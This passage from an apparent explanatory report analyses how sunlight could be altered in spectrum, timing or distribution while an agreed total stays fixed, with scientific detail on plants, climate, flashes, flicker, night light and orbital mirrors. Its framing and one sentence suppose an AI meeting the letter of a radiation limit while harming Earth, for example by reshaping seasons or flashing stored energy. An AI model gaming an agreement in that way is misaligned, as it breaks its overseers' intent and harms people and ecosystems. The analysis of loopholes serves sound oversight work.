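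Far-red light would do little to help plants after the swap, though, because sunlight already contains it. For every 100 photons in the photosynthetic band, the Sun sends about 17 in the far-red, for a total of 117 that plants can use. If half of the band moved beyond 750 nm, 50 visible and 17 far-red photons would remain, or 57 percent of the original number. If that half moved into the far-red instead, the 30 percent limit would let plants use only about 21 far-red photons for every 50 visible ones, or 61 percent of the original number. Plants would also grow long, weak stems, as they do when other plants shade them. Zhen and colleagues expect this stretching to keep the useful share of far-red below about 20 percent for most crops.

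Battistuzzi, Cocola and colleagues (2023), in *Growth and Photosynthetic Efficiency of Microalgae and Plants*, grew four kinds of algae, a moss and thale cress under two lamps. One imitated the Sun and the other a red dwarf, a small cool star that emits mostly infrared. Both lamps gave about 4.3 W/m² of visible light, but the red-dwarf lamp gave 10.2 W/m² in total and the solar lamp only 5.6. The extra 80 percent in total power brought no clear gain in growth. The algae and the cress grew about equally well under both lamps, and the moss grew more slowly under the red-dwarf lamp. Under far-red light alone, two of the algae did not grow at all and the moss turned yellowish. The light in all the experiments was very dim, about a hundredth of full sunlight. Because the two lamps gave the same amount of visible light, the comparison doesn't show how much a cut in visible light would reduce growth.

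A few organisms would do better than the rest because they can use far-red light. About a dozen known cyanobacteria from caves, sands and other shaded places can make special chlorophylls that absorb it, according to *Oxygenic photosynthetic responses of cyanobacteria exposed under an M-dwarf starlight simulator*. *An Agnostic Machine Learning Model of Photosynthetic Habitability* (2026) describes a hypothetical kind of photosynthesis that would use light at 1,000–1,100 nm. Around the coolest stars it would perform at least twice as well as the kind on Earth, but no organism is known to have it. At the same total power, a star at 3,000 K would supply existing plants with only about a fifth as much energy that can split water as a star like the Sun, according to *Photosynthetic exergy I*.

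### Ice, air and the colour of sunlight

A redder spectrum also warms the planet. Air scatters light in proportion to $1/\lambda^4$, so it scatters violet light at 400 nm about nine times as strongly as deep red light at 700 nm. Some of the scattered light goes back to space. Air scatters little near infrared, and water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of it on the way down.

When a planet cools, ice spreads over dark ocean and reflects more sunlight, which cools the planet further. Fresh ice and snow reflect most visible light but absorb much more of the near infrared, so this feedback is weaker under redder light.

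Shields, Meadows and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Host Star Spectral Energy Distribution and Ice-Albedo Feedback*, tested how much the colour of starlight matters when the total stays the same. They used measured or composite spectra of several stars and scaled each to about 1,360 W/m². Their work had three stages:

1. A detailed model of a single column of air calculated how much of each star's light a planet would reflect over ocean, land, snow and several kinds of ice.
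2. A simple climate model, divided only by latitude, used these values to find the temperature and the ice line, the latitude closest to the equator that ice reaches. For present-day Earth this model gave a mean temperature of 12 °C, about three degrees too cold.
3. A three-dimensional climate model of the kind used for Earth, CCSM4, simulated winds, clouds and sea ice on a planet covered by an ocean 50 m deep. It ran for 37 years under today's sunlight and then for 40 years under each new spectrum and total.

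The table shows the results of the third stage, for a planet with a 24-hour day and today's carbon dioxide level. The second column gives the share of each star's power at wavelengths longer than 700 nm. The totals are percentages of today's sunlight.

| Spectrum | Beyond 700 nm | Total that gives 14–16 °C | Ice line at that total | Total at which the ocean freezes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD 128167, a star at about 6,700 K | 41% | 105% | 60° | 98% |
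| Sun | 53% | 100% | 58° | 92% |
| AD Leonis, a red dwarf | 95% | 90% | 59° | 73% |

The differences at equal watts were very large. At 100 percent, ice on the hotter star's planet reached a latitude of about 15° and covered roughly three-quarters of the globe, compared with 15 percent under the Sun, although only about 12 percent of the power, 165 W/m², had moved from infrared to shorter wavelengths. At 90 percent, the planet under the Sun's spectrum froze over completely and averaged 215 K (−58 °C), while the red dwarf's planet averaged 288 K (15 °C), about the same as Earth today.

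Most of that gap came from gases that absorb near infrared, but ice also contributed. In the three-dimensional model, cold bare ice reflects 67 percent of visible light and 30 percent of near infrared. Weighted by the spectra in the table, and ignoring what the air absorbs, the ice would reflect about 52 percent of the hotter star's light, 47 percent of the Sun's and 32 percent of the red dwarf's. To test this effect, Shields and colleagues lowered the reflectivity of all ice and snow on the red dwarf's planet to 20 percent. The planet grew warmer and lost ice, especially in the runs with the least starlight, where ice had covered more of the planet. When they removed scattering by air from the single-column model, icy surfaces still reflected more of the hotter star's light than of the red dwarf's.

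Rugheimer and colleagues found the same trend in their twelve model planets around stars from 4,250 to 7,000 K. Planets around hotter stars had cooler surfaces because they reflected more of the shorter-wavelength light. Their model has no ice that can spread or melt, so scattering and absorption in the air are enough to produce the trend.

The exact freezing points are less certain. The three-dimensional model has no land, ocean currents or drifting ice. Ocean currents carry heat towards the ice, so leaving them out makes the planet freeze too easily. The model also divides the reflectivity of ice into just two bands, visible and near infrared. Every run began warm, and a planet that was already frozen would need much more sunlight to thaw. None of this is likely to reverse the order of the three stars, which follows from measured properties of ice, air and water vapour.

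The swap that halved the photosynthetic band would raise the share of power beyond 700 nm from 53 to about 72 percent, nearly halfway between the Sun's share and AD Leonis's. If the climate responds roughly in proportion to this shift, Earth would warm as much as it would with 5 percent more sunlight, which has about the same warming effect as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide three times. Plants would then face a much hotter climate as well as half the photosynthetic light.

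Even if the temperature were brought back down, the climate would differ from the old one. On the red dwarf's planet at 90 percent, rainfall was about 10 percent lower than under the full Sun almost everywhere except at the poles, even though the mean temperatures differed by less than one degree. The air absorbed more of the light, so less reached the surface to evaporate water. The upper air was warmer, and the planet had fewer clouds at most heights.

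### When the whole budget arrives as heat

If thermal infrared replaced all sunlight at equal watts, as with a closed shell around the Sun, Earth would have no daylight. It would not freeze, because thermal infrared would still warm it.

A textbook climate model gives a rough idea of the temperature. It treats the air as a single layer that lets sunlight through but absorbs a share $\varepsilon$ of any heat radiation, from above or below. Let $S$ be the sunlight that the ground absorbs and $F$ the heat radiation arriving from space, both averaged over the globe, and let $G$ be the heat radiation that the ground emits. The layer absorbs $\varepsilon(F+G)$ and emits half of this upwards and half downwards. The ground then gains $S$, the part of $F$ that gets through and the layer's downward half:

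$$G = S + (1-\varepsilon)F + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon(F+G)$$

Solving for $G$, and using the law that a warm surface emits $\sigma T^4$, gives

$$\sigma T^4 = \frac{S}{1-\varepsilon/2} + F$$

where $\sigma$ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m² per K⁴. Today $F$ is practically zero. About 30 percent of the average 340 W/m² of sunlight is reflected, which leaves 238 W/m² for $S$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.78, the formula gives 288 K, or 15 °C, close to the real average.

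If all 340 W/m² arrived as thermal infrared instead, Earth would reflect almost none of it, so $F$ would be 340 and $S$ zero. The ground would settle at 278 K, or 5 °C. Earth would absorb more energy because it reflected less, but it would also lose its greenhouse effect, which depends on sunlight getting in more easily than heat gets out. These two changes would nearly cancel. If half of the budget arrived as thermal infrared, the light for plants would fall by half, but the ground would cool by only about 5 degrees, to 283 K, so temperature would be a poor warning of this kind of change.

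Photosynthesis would stop in the all-infrared case. Chlorophyll needs photons of about 1.8 electronvolts to split water, and a typical photon from a body at 300 K carries about a fourteenth of that. A plant could not use fourteen of these photons instead, because its leaves, at nearly the same temperature, would emit such photons as fast as they absorbed them.

The temperature of a radiation source limits how much of its energy can do work rather than only warm things. By the Carnot limit for heat engines, the usable share is at most $1-T_0/T$, where $T$ is the temperature of the source and $T_0$ that of the surroundings. With surroundings at 288 K, this is 95 percent for sunlight, which comes from a surface at about 5,800 K, and 4 percent for radiation from a source at 300 K. If the whole sky glowed evenly at 278 K over ground at 278 K, the usable share would be zero. No temperature differences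 would drive winds or rain, although the planet would still absorb and emit its full 340 W/m².

People would run out of food within about a year. Oxygen would last far longer, because the decay of all the world's plants and soil carbon would use up less than 1 percent of the oxygen in the air. The hotter 630 K shell at Mercury's distance would appear as a warm patch of sky, and mirrors could in principle focus its heat on engines that turned up to about half of it into work. With enough engines and lamps, people could grow some crops, but wild plants could not use the heat.

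### Waste heat from a swarm

The amount of heat a swarm sends to Earth depends partly on the temperature of its collectors. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere of solar cells that Peters studied would be at around 400 K and could convert at most 25 percent of the light, according to pv magazine.

The 400 K follows from the same energy balance as the 630 K at Mercury's distance. Just outside Earth's orbit, the outer face of a closed sphere has to emit about 1,361 W/m², and a black surface does that at 394 K. If the inner face is equally warm and black, it emits the same 1,361 W/m² inwards. This heat falls on every part of Earth, day and night, and is four times the average sunlight. If direct sunlight still arrives too, the formula above gives a ground temperature of about 419 K, 131 degrees warmer than today. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*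 gives a rise of 140 degrees for the complete sphere in Peters's study, which is close to the result of this simple model.

*Dyson Spheres*, a 2020 analysis, also uses separate values for how well a sphere's inner surface absorbs starlight and how well it absorbs the sphere's own heat. It tracks photons that cross the interior several times before they escape or the surface absorbs them. A sphere with a mirror-like inner face would therefore send different radiation to Earth from one with a black inner face, even if both collected the same power.

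Peters's partial sphere, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would contain 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Of the 22 percent of the Sun's output that its panels intercept, 4 points would become electricity (1.56 × 10²⁵ W), and the other 18 would become heat if the panels absorbed all the light that fell on them. If they emitted it equally from both faces, half would go inwards, and its average strength over Earth's surface would be

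$$0.5\times 0.18\times\frac{1361}{2.13^2}\approx 27\ \text{W/m}^2$$

This ignores heat that lands on other panels. In the simple climate model it would warm the ground by about 5 degrees, more than the 3-degree limit Peters gives. His design has a black outer layer to cool the cells, which would send more of the heat outwards and may account for the difference. The panels' orientation and coating can therefore matter as much to Earth as their number.

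In the same model, 3 degrees of warming would take about 16 W/m² of heat, nearly 5 percent of the total budget. A clause that limited only sunlight would not cover this heat. Neither would one that counted only radiation from the direction of the Sun, because this sphere surrounds Earth and its heat comes from every part of the sky. An agreement has to count waste heat as incoming radiation. Otherwise it could allow enough waste heat to make Earth uninhabitable while the Sun's own light stayed at 1,361 W/m².

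Counting heat radiation in the same total as sunlight still lets a sunshade offset the heat. If the shade blocked 16 W/m² of sunlight, in the simple model the ground would stay within half a degree of its present temperature, but plants would get 5 percent less light. The owner of a swarm wants sunlight and has to get rid of waste heat anyway, so the cheapest way to comply with a single total would be to supply as much of Earth's budget as possible as heat and keep the sunlight.

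## Pulses, flicker and light at night

A watt is one joule per second, so a budget in watts needs an averaging period. Sunlight averages 340 W/m² over the whole globe, which adds up to about 29 megajoules per square metre over the 86,400 seconds in a day. If an agreement fixes only that daily total, the energy could arrive steadily, in one hour or in a single flash.

### Flashes that burn

According to Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), a US government handbook, the flash from a large explosion, whose heat arrives over several seconds, severely burns bare skin at roughly 0.3–0.4 MJ/m². Dry leaves and grass catch fire at similar exposures. That much energy is about 1 percent of the day's total, or what average sunlight delivers in 17 minutes.

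Suppose a sunshade dimmed the Sun by 1.2 percent all day, and mirrors returned the missing energy in one five-second flash over the whole globe. The daily total would be unchanged, but the flash would severely burn anyone with bare skin in the open. The 1.2 percent figure ignores absorption and scattering by the air, so causing these burns would take a somewhat larger share of the day's sunlight.

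The table shows how much of the budget such a flash would use under different averaging periods, assuming a severe burn takes 0.35 MJ/m².

| Averaging period | Budget per square metre | Share used by the flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.02 MJ | 17 times the whole budget |
| 1 hour | 1.2 MJ | 29% |
| 1 day | 29 MJ | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 10,700 MJ | 0.003% |

With a yearly average, a tolerance wide enough for the Sun's own variation would also allow more than 20 of these flashes a year, even without any dimming to offset them.

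Averaging the energy budget over a very short period rules out a flash over the whole globe, but still allows one over a smaller area. In one second Earth receives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ J, enough to deliver 0.35 MJ/m² to 500,000 km², roughly the area of Spain. A limit on flashes therefore has to restrict the energy each place receives in each second.

The same energy does little harm when it arrives slowly. Clear midday sunlight delivers 0.35 MJ/m² in about six minutes, and nobody's skin chars. If skin behaves like a deep block of uniform material, a steady pulse of fluence $H$ lasting $t$ seconds warms its surface by

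$$\Delta T=\frac{2aH}{b\sqrt{\pi t}}$$

where $a$ is the share of the light that the skin absorbs and $b$ measures how readily it draws heat inwards, about 1,200 in SI units. With $a$ at 0.6, a five-second pulse of 0.35 MJ/m² warms the surface by almost 90 degrees. Spread over 17 minutes, the same energy warms it by about 6 degrees, and in reality by less, because blood and moving air carry heat away. Glasstone and Dolan's burn thresholds follow the same pattern. Larger explosions release their heat more slowly, and it takes more energy per square metre to cause the same burn.

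### Dose and rate

Many chemical effects of light depend on the dose, which is the irradiance multiplied by the time, and hardly at all on the rate at which the energy arrives. The chemists Robert Bunsen and Henry Roscoe established this rule, now called the reciprocity law, in the 1850s and 1860s. Under the law, light of half the strength has the same effect if it shines for twice as long. The law holds when each photon changes one molecule and the change lasts. The ozone loss from a gamma-ray burst follows nearly the same rule.

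The reciprocity law fails when something else happens between one photon and the next. In 1900 the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild found that faint stars darkened his photographic plates less than the law predicted. The darkening depended on the irradiance times $t^{p}$, where $t$ is the exposure time and $p$ was about 0.86, so a star half as bright needed about 2.2 times the exposure time instead of twice.

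For ultraviolet on skin, the law holds well enough within a day that safety rules rely on it. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection sets its limit as a dose of 30 J/m² over eight hours, with each wavelength weighted by the harm it does. The limit is the same whether the dose arrives in a minute or over eight hours.

Over longer periods, the rate of exposure matters because skin repairs damage. Antony Young and colleagues (1996) found that human skin removes half of the most common kind of DNA damage from ultraviolet in about 33 hours. At that speed, someone who gets the same dose every day never carries more than about 2.5 days' worth of damage. If a month's ultraviolet arrived in one day, they would carry 30 days' worth, about 12 times as much. The real difference would probably be larger, because repair slows when cells are badly damaged and skin would have no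 time to tan or thicken.

Plants, many plankton and most animals other than mammals have the enzyme photolyase, which uses blue light and UV-A to repair DNA. A dose of UV-B at midnight, without the visible light that normally comes with it, would therefore harm them more than the same dose at noon.

The rate matters to plants for another reason: their photosynthetic machinery can hold only a little energy at a time, and needs thousandths to hundredths of a second to pass it on before using more light. In 1932 Robert Emerson and William Arnold gave algae flashes lasting about a hundred-thousandth of a second. However bright the flash, the algae released no more than about one oxygen molecule for every 2,500 chlorophyll molecules.

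Daniel Tennessen and colleagues (1995) tested how long a pulse of light can last before leaves start to waste it. They lit tomato leaves with red diodes that were on 1 percent of the time at 5,000 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, two and a half times full sunlight, which gave an average of 50 micromoles. With pulses of 1.5 microseconds, the leaves photosynthesised as much as under steady light of the same average intensity, because they could store the energy from each pulse and use it in the dark gap that followed. With pulses of 2 milliseconds and gaps of 198 milliseconds, photosynthesis fell by half, although the leaves received the same number of photons.

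Longer bursts would waste more light. A common approximation is that a leaf photosynthesizes at a fraction $I/(I+K)$ of its maximum rate, where $I$ is the light and $K$ is the light at which it reaches half that rate. A leaf that gets $K$ for 12 hours makes as much sugar as it would in 6 hours at its maximum rate. If all that light came in one hour, the leaf would run at 92 percent of its maximum rate for that hour and make only 15 percent as much sugar. This calculation leaves out any damage from light 12 times as strong.

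### Flicker

On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television alternated red and blue frames about 12 times a second for roughly four seconds. Around 685 viewers, most of them children, went to hospital. Graham Harding, a specialist in light-triggered epilepsy, wrote in *Nature Medicine* in 1998 that 560 of them had confirmed seizures and that about three-quarters of those 560 had no history of epilepsy.

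In a review for the Epilepsy Foundation of America, Robert Fisher and colleagues (2005) estimated that light triggers seizures in about one person in 10,000, and in one in 4,000 between the ages of 5 and 24. At today's world population, the overall rate comes to about 800,000 people. Flashes become risky at about three per second and are most dangerous at around 15–25 per second. The risk starts when the flashing area fills about a tenth of the central field of view. Sunlight flickering through a row of trees can trigger a seizure in someone riding past in a car.

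If sunlight flickered 12 times a second, the whole outdoor scene would flash. Television viewers can look away from the screen, but people outdoors would have to find shelter or cover an eye. Covering one eye reduces the risk of a seizure because the brain responds less to flicker seen with only one eye. Many people at risk would not know it until their first seizure.

Even a one-second average would not show this flicker, because each second contains 12 complete cycles and the average stays at 1,361 W/m². The averaging period would have to be much shorter than one flash, around a hundredth of a second or less, with instruments sampling at least that fast.

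### Light at night

Darkness is part of the natural timing of radiation, and light far too weak to matter in an energy budget can end it. Light at night is usually measured in lux, which weights each wavelength by how well the eye sees it. For sunlight, 1 W/m² is about 110 lux. White LED light contains almost no infrared, so 1 W/m² of it gives around 300 lux.

| Light at the ground | Lux | W/m² |
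|---|---|---|
| Clear, moonless night | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Full Moon, high in the sky | 0.26 | 0.0024 |
| LED street lighting | 10 | 0.03 |
| Midday Sun, clear sky | 100,000 | 900 |

The solar power reaching Earth varies naturally by about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ W. If that much extra sunlight fell evenly on Earth's night side, and two-thirds of it passed through the air, the ground would receive about 0.37 W/m², or 40 lux. This is about 150 times as bright as a full Moon and bright enough to read by. A total energy budget that tolerated changes as large as the Sun's natural variation would therefore allow the whole night side to be lit this brightly.

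Forty lux is enough to affect the human body clock. Andrew Phillips and colleagues (2019) exposed 55 people to evening light of different strengths and measured their melatonin, a hormone the body releases at night. On average, about 25 lux at the eye cut melatonin by half. The most sensitive person needed 6 lux and the least sensitive 350. Permanent light of 40 lux would not have to ruin people's sleep, but they would have to close their curtains to get darkness.

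Wild animals and plants have fewer ways to avoid artificial light at night. Eva Knop and colleagues (2017) put street lamps in seven Swiss meadows that had always been dark at night and compared these meadows with seven that stayed dark. Insects visited flowers in the lit meadows 62 percent less often at night. Cabbage thistles there produced 13 percent less fruit, even though plenty of insects visited them by day. In southern England, Douglas Boyes and colleagues (2021) counted 47 percent fewer moth caterpillars in hedgerows under street lights than in similar unlit ones. Knop's experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect because the researchers added the light themselves.

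Some of the evidence on birds comes from a memorial in New York that shines two columns of searchlight beams into the sky each September. Benjamin Van Doren and colleagues (2017) tracked migrating birds there by radar on seven nights over seven years, and estimated that the lights affected 1.1 million birds. Birds gathered in the beams at up to 20 times their normal density, circling and calling. When the operators switched the lights off, the birds dispersed within minutes. The beams are much more concentrated than moonlight, so these results are better evidence about the effects of bright spots than of a generally brighter night.

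Many plants tell the season from the length of the night. Karl Hamner and James Bonner found in 1938 that cocklebur, a weed that flowers when nights grow long, would not flower if a minute of light interrupted each long night. Growers now use this method to delay flowering in chrysanthemums. Lin Meng and colleagues (2022) compared the seasonal timing of trees and shrubs across the United States with satellite maps of night light. Where nights were brighter, leaf buds opened about nine days earlier and leaves changed colour about six days later. Cities are warmer as well as brighter. The researchers allowed for temperature, but this kind of comparison can't fully separate the effects of warmth and light.

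### Sunlight from orbiting mirrors

The California company Reflect Orbital plans to sell sunlight after dark. Its satellites would use large mirrors to light solar farms, building sites, fields and rescue operations. It plans to have 1,000 satellites in 2028, 5,000 by 2030 and up to 50,000 by 2035, according to BGR's *Astronomers Object To This New Sunlight-As-A-Service Program*. SlashGear's *Reflect Orbital Approved To Launch A Mirrored Satellite For Sunlight Redirection* reports that the company promises to light areas as small as 5 km across, with brightness ranging from that of a bright Moon to that of the noon Sun.

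In 1993 the Russian experiment Znamya 2 unfolded a reflective sheet about 20 m wide and swept a spot of light roughly as bright as a full Moon across the ground. *Atmospheric Light Pollution by Proposed Reflect Orbital Space Mirrors* (Kocifaj, Bakos and Kundracik, 2026) calculates how brightly Eärendil-1, the planned demonstration satellite, would light the ground. Its mirror would be 18 m square, at a height of about 600 km. Tilted at 45°, it would catch about 312 kW of sunlight and reflect 90 percent of it. Clear but slightly hazy air would let through two-thirds of the reflected light. The remaining 188 kW would fall on a circle 5 km across, giving 0.0096 W/m² or about 1 lux, four times the light of a full Moon.

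The later mirrors would be 54 m square, each giving about 9.5 lux, as much as street lighting. Four hundred of them lighting the same spot from halfway up the sky would deliver about 22 W/m², or 2.4 percent of the Sun's illumination. By the same arithmetic, matching the noon Sun would take 10,000 to 17,000 mirrors on one spot at once. With 50,000 satellites spread around the globe, only a small share would be in range of any one place, so the promise of noon sunlight looks unrealistic, although the mirrors could easily match moonlight or street lighting.

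The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed the satellite Eärendil-1 on 9 July 2026. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) gives it two years, about one for operation and the rest for bringing it down. The licence covers the satellite's radio and its plan for avoiding space debris. The FCC held in the order that it has no authority over the satellite's mirror.

Reflect Orbital's *Application* (2025) gave 24 April 2026 as the earliest launch date, but the company missed it. David (2026) reports in *Reflect Orbital wants to launch thousands of sunlight-beaming mirrors to space* that by mid-November 2026 the company expected to launch its first satellite in 2027. That will probably be Eärendil-0, which has no mirror and will only test the spacecraft's controls and communications. BGR says it will launch in April 2027 at the earliest. Lack of money does not seem to be the cause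 of the delay, since the company announced another 73.5 million dollars in November, according to Clubic's *Des milliers de satellites-miroirs pour renvoyer la lumière du Soleil*. In October the company had rescue volunteers train at night near Lone Pine, California, under floodlights set to imitate the beam.

Astronomers object mainly because air scatters light out of the beam, no matter how accurately the mirror is aimed. Kocifaj and colleagues find that, 14 km from the centre of a spot lit by one 54 m mirror, most of the sky would be brighter than under a full Moon. With 400 mirrors, the glow would be obvious from 80 km away. They assume a cloudless sky, and clouds in the beam would spread the light quite differently.

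Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, estimates that 5,000 mirror satellites would brighten the night sky background by 20–30 percent at an observatory outside their direct beams, and 50,000 would brighten it by 200–300 percent. At the best observatories, artificial skyglow is less than 1 percent, and 10 percent makes a site unsuitable for the most demanding work. Exposure times grow in proportion to the background, so tripling it would turn a one-hour observation into a three-hour one. These estimates depend on how much light an imperfect mirror scatters to the side, and the mirrors' exact specifications are not public. *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy* (2025) calls an earlier version of the plan "potentially ruinous to ground-based astronomy".

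The American Astronomical Society (2026) argues that even one satellite would do significant harm. It warns, among other things, that glare could briefly blind drivers and pilots, and that people who happen to see the mirror through a telescope could injure their eyes. The company replied that an injury would require a telescope with a lens more than 12 inches (30 cm) wide, pointed straight at the satellite. The FCC accepted this and judged the likelihood of harm extremely small. It declined a request from the International Astronomical Union to keep the beam at least 160 km from observatories.

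Biologists and sleep researchers sent the FCC many findings like those above, including Knop's meadow experiment. The agency found that they did not show significant harm from a single satellite, and it refused to consider the planned fleet. This is reasonable for Eärendil-1, since street lamps shine all night, while a satellite at this height crosses the sky in minutes. It is a weak argument for a fleet meant to provide light around the clock. After the approval, DarkSky International, a group that campaigns against light pollution, acknowledged that the licence covers only one satellite but said that it still showed a significant gap in the regulation of new space technologies, SlashGear reports. Critics say it remains unclear which authority should assess the environmental effects of such a satellite. In earlier comments to the FCC, DarkSky had warned that a satellite out of control could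 tumble and flash light randomly across the ground for up to a year, but the FCC thought this unlikely.

Reflect Orbital promises to ask local authorities before it lights an area, to avoid observatories and protected habitats, and to publish its operations in advance. Clubic reports that the company's satellites would stay dark when no customer wants light. Chief executive Ben Nowack told Aerospace America that the company had "implemented a lot of design changes" in response to criticism. The licence requires the company to keep the commitments it made to the agency, including one to coordinate with NASA and the National Science Foundation on protecting astronomy. Air would still scatter the light, and the promises about where to aim depend mostly on the company's own conduct.

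If all of the project's 50,000 large mirrors shone on the ground at once, they would deliver about 85 gigawatts. That is less than a thousandth of the Sun's natural variation, so a limit on total watts would not constrain them.

### Short dimming

A solar eclipse weakens sunlight for an hour or two. The Moon's disc has about 7 percent of the area of Earth's, so at the middle of a total eclipse the Moon blocks up to 7 percent of the sunlight on its way to Earth. Over the day, the loss is about 1 percent. A clause that fixed the total for every second, or even every day, would need an exception for eclipses. It could instead allow a tolerance of 1 percent, but that would be nearly enough energy for the burning flash.

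Air near the ground usually cools by 1–5 °C during a deep eclipse and tends to be coldest 5–20 minutes after the darkest moment. Cloud and nearby sea reduce the cooling. Edward Hanna and colleagues (2016) found an average fall of only about 0.8 °C at British weather stations during the March 2015 eclipse, when the Moon covered most of the Sun and much of the country was cloudy.

Clouds also respond to solar eclipses, but satellite data long misrepresented how, because the software that identifies clouds registered the Moon's shadow as a change in the clouds. Victor Trees and colleagues (2024), in *Clouds dissipate quickly during solar eclipses as the land surface cools*, corrected for the shadow in satellite data from three eclipses between 2005 and 2016. Over land, small fair-weather clouds began to disappear when the Moon covered only about 15 percent of the Sun. These clouds form when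 warm ground sends moist air upwards. As the ground cools, the rising air weakens and the clouds evaporate. Simulations of the rising air showed that the change started at even smaller coverage and took time to reach the clouds. The same clouds changed little over the ocean, whose surface hardly cools in an hour.

With fewer clouds, more of the remaining sunlight reaches the ground, so the surface loses less energy than it would from the dimming alone. Trees and colleagues propose their results as a test for models of sunshades in space. Weeks of dimming would give the oceans and winds time to respond, and an eclipse is too short to show those effects. But it shows that a sunshade could clear fair-weather clouds over land within an hour or so, even if extra sunlight later in the day brought the total back to its agreed value.

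## How sunlight is shared between latitudes and seasons

Changes in Earth's orbit and axis shift sunlight between latitudes and seasons over thousands of years but hardly alter the total Earth receives each year. About 20,000 years ago, when ice sheets covered Canada and Scandinavia, that total was within about 0.01 percent of today's, assuming the Sun was as bright then as it is now.

### Why the yearly total hardly changes

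Earth's orbit is an ellipse whose eccentricity $e$ measures how far it departs from a circle. Let $a$ be half the ellipse's long axis and $S$ the power per square metre of sunlight at distance $a$ from the Sun. When Earth, with radius $R$, is at distance $r$ from the Sun, it intercepts sunlight with a power of $S(a/r)^2\pi R^2$. The yearly total therefore depends on the average of $(a/r)^2$ over the year.

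Berger and Loutre (1994), in *Precession, Eccentricity, Obliquity, Insolation and Paleoclimates*, find this average from Kepler's second law, by which the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. If $v$ is Earth's angle around its orbit and $T$ the length of the year, the law gives

$$r^2\frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{2\pi a^2\sqrt{1-e^2}}{T}$$

Solving for $dt/r^2$ and integrating over one orbit gives

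$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T\left(\frac{a}{r}\right)^2dt=\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-e^2}}\int_0^{2\pi}dv=(1-e^2)^{-1/2}$$

The distance $r$ cancels because sunlight is strongest where Earth moves fastest, so Earth receives the same energy for every degree it travels around the Sun. The other planets' gravity changes $e$ but leaves $a$ and $T$ practically constant, so if the Sun's output is steady, the yearly total depends only on $e$.

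Over the past 2.6 million years, $e$ has varied between about 0 and 0.07. The formula gives a factor of 1 for a circular orbit and 1.0025 for $e=0.07$, so the total changes by about 0.25 percent, or 0.8 W/m² averaged over the globe. This change is three times the Sun's natural variation, but it takes tens of thousands of years.

Axial tilt does not appear in the formula, because a sphere presents the same disc to the Sun whichever way its axis points. Neither does precession, the slow turning of Earth's axis and orbit that changes the date when Earth is closest to the Sun. That date is now about 3 January but was in mid-July 10,000 years ago.

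Precession does not change the yearly total at any latitude, because the Sun's path across the sky depends on how far Earth has travelled around its orbit since the equinox, and each degree of travel brings the same energy. Changes in tilt move energy between latitudes. By the same method, increasing the tilt from 22° to 24.5° raises the yearly average at each pole by 17 W/m² (11 percent) and lowers it at the equator by 3.6 W/m².

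| | Range | Main periods (years) | Yearly total, whole Earth | Yearly total at one latitude | Seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0–0.07 | 100,000 and 400,000 | Changes by up to 0.25% | Changes by the same percentage everywhere | Sets how strongly precession acts |
| Tilt | 22–24.5° | 41,000 | No change | More tilt favours the poles | More tilt strengthens them in both hemispheres |
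| Precession | Full circle | 19,000 and 23,000 | No change | No change | Strengthens them in one hemisphere and weakens them in the other |

### Summer sunlight in the far north

Seasonal sunlight varies far more than the yearly total. Averaged over a day, the insolation at latitude $\varphi$ is

$$W=\frac{S}{\pi}\left(\frac{a}{r}\right)^2\left(H\sin\varphi\sin\delta+\cos\varphi\cos\delta\sin H\right)$$

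Here $\delta$ is the latitude where the Sun is overhead at noon, and $H$ is half the length of the day as an angle, given by $\cos H=-\tan\varphi\tan\delta$. At midsummer $\delta$ equals the tilt. Climate scientists often use 65° N because the large ice sheets of the past grew on land around that latitude.

For midsummer at 65° N today, the formula gives about 478 W/m². With $e$ at 0.05, it gives 567 W/m² for the most favourable tilt and Earth closest to the Sun in June, and 426 W/m² for the least favourable tilt and Earth farthest from the Sun in June. These orbital conditions seldom coincide, and the actual range over the past million years is roughly 440–560 W/m². The difference of about 120 W/m² is a quarter of today's value, so in percentage terms midsummer sunlight has varied about a hundred times as much as the yearly total.

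The peak intensity of sunlight somewhat exaggerates the effect of precession. When Earth is closest to the Sun in northern summer, it moves faster through that part of its orbit, so summer sunlight is more intense but the season is shorter. Berger and Loutre find that the length of a season has varied between 82.5 and 100 days over the past million years.

A clause that fixed the yearly total separately for each latitude would rule out the effect of tilt but still allow the full effect of precession. An AI with enough shades and mirrors could reproduce the precession cycle in one year instead of over 20,000 years.

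### How the orbit times the ice ages

In the early twentieth century the Serbian scientist Milutin Milankovitch proposed that ice sheets grow when northern summers are too weak to melt the winter's snow. James Hays, John Imbrie and Nicholas Shackleton tested the idea in 1976 with sediment from the southern Indian Ocean, and found cycles of about 100,000, 41,000, 23,000 and 19,000 years. Scientists had expected a single precession cycle of 21,000 years. Berger independently calculated that there should be two, of 23,000 and 19,000 years, and the match with the sediment record made the theory much more convincing.

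Researchers have found it harder to tell whether tilt or precession ends an ice age. Precession takes about 21,000 years and half a tilt cycle about 20,500, so small dating errors can make one look like the other. Barker, Lisiecki and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct roles for precession, obliquity and eccentricity in Pleistocene 100kyr glacial cycles*, avoided this problem by studying the shape of each thaw, which required dates accurate only to about 10,000 years.

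Barker and colleagues compared three records of oxygen in the shells of foraminifera, single-celled organisms that live on the sea floor. Ice sheets store water rich in light oxygen, which leaves more heavy oxygen in the sea and in the shells. The shells are an imperfect record of ice because they also respond to the temperature of deep water. Barker and colleagues placed the records on four timescales, three of which did not assume any link to Earth's orbit. For each thaw, they marked the start, the fastest melting, the point with the least ice and the fastest return of ice.

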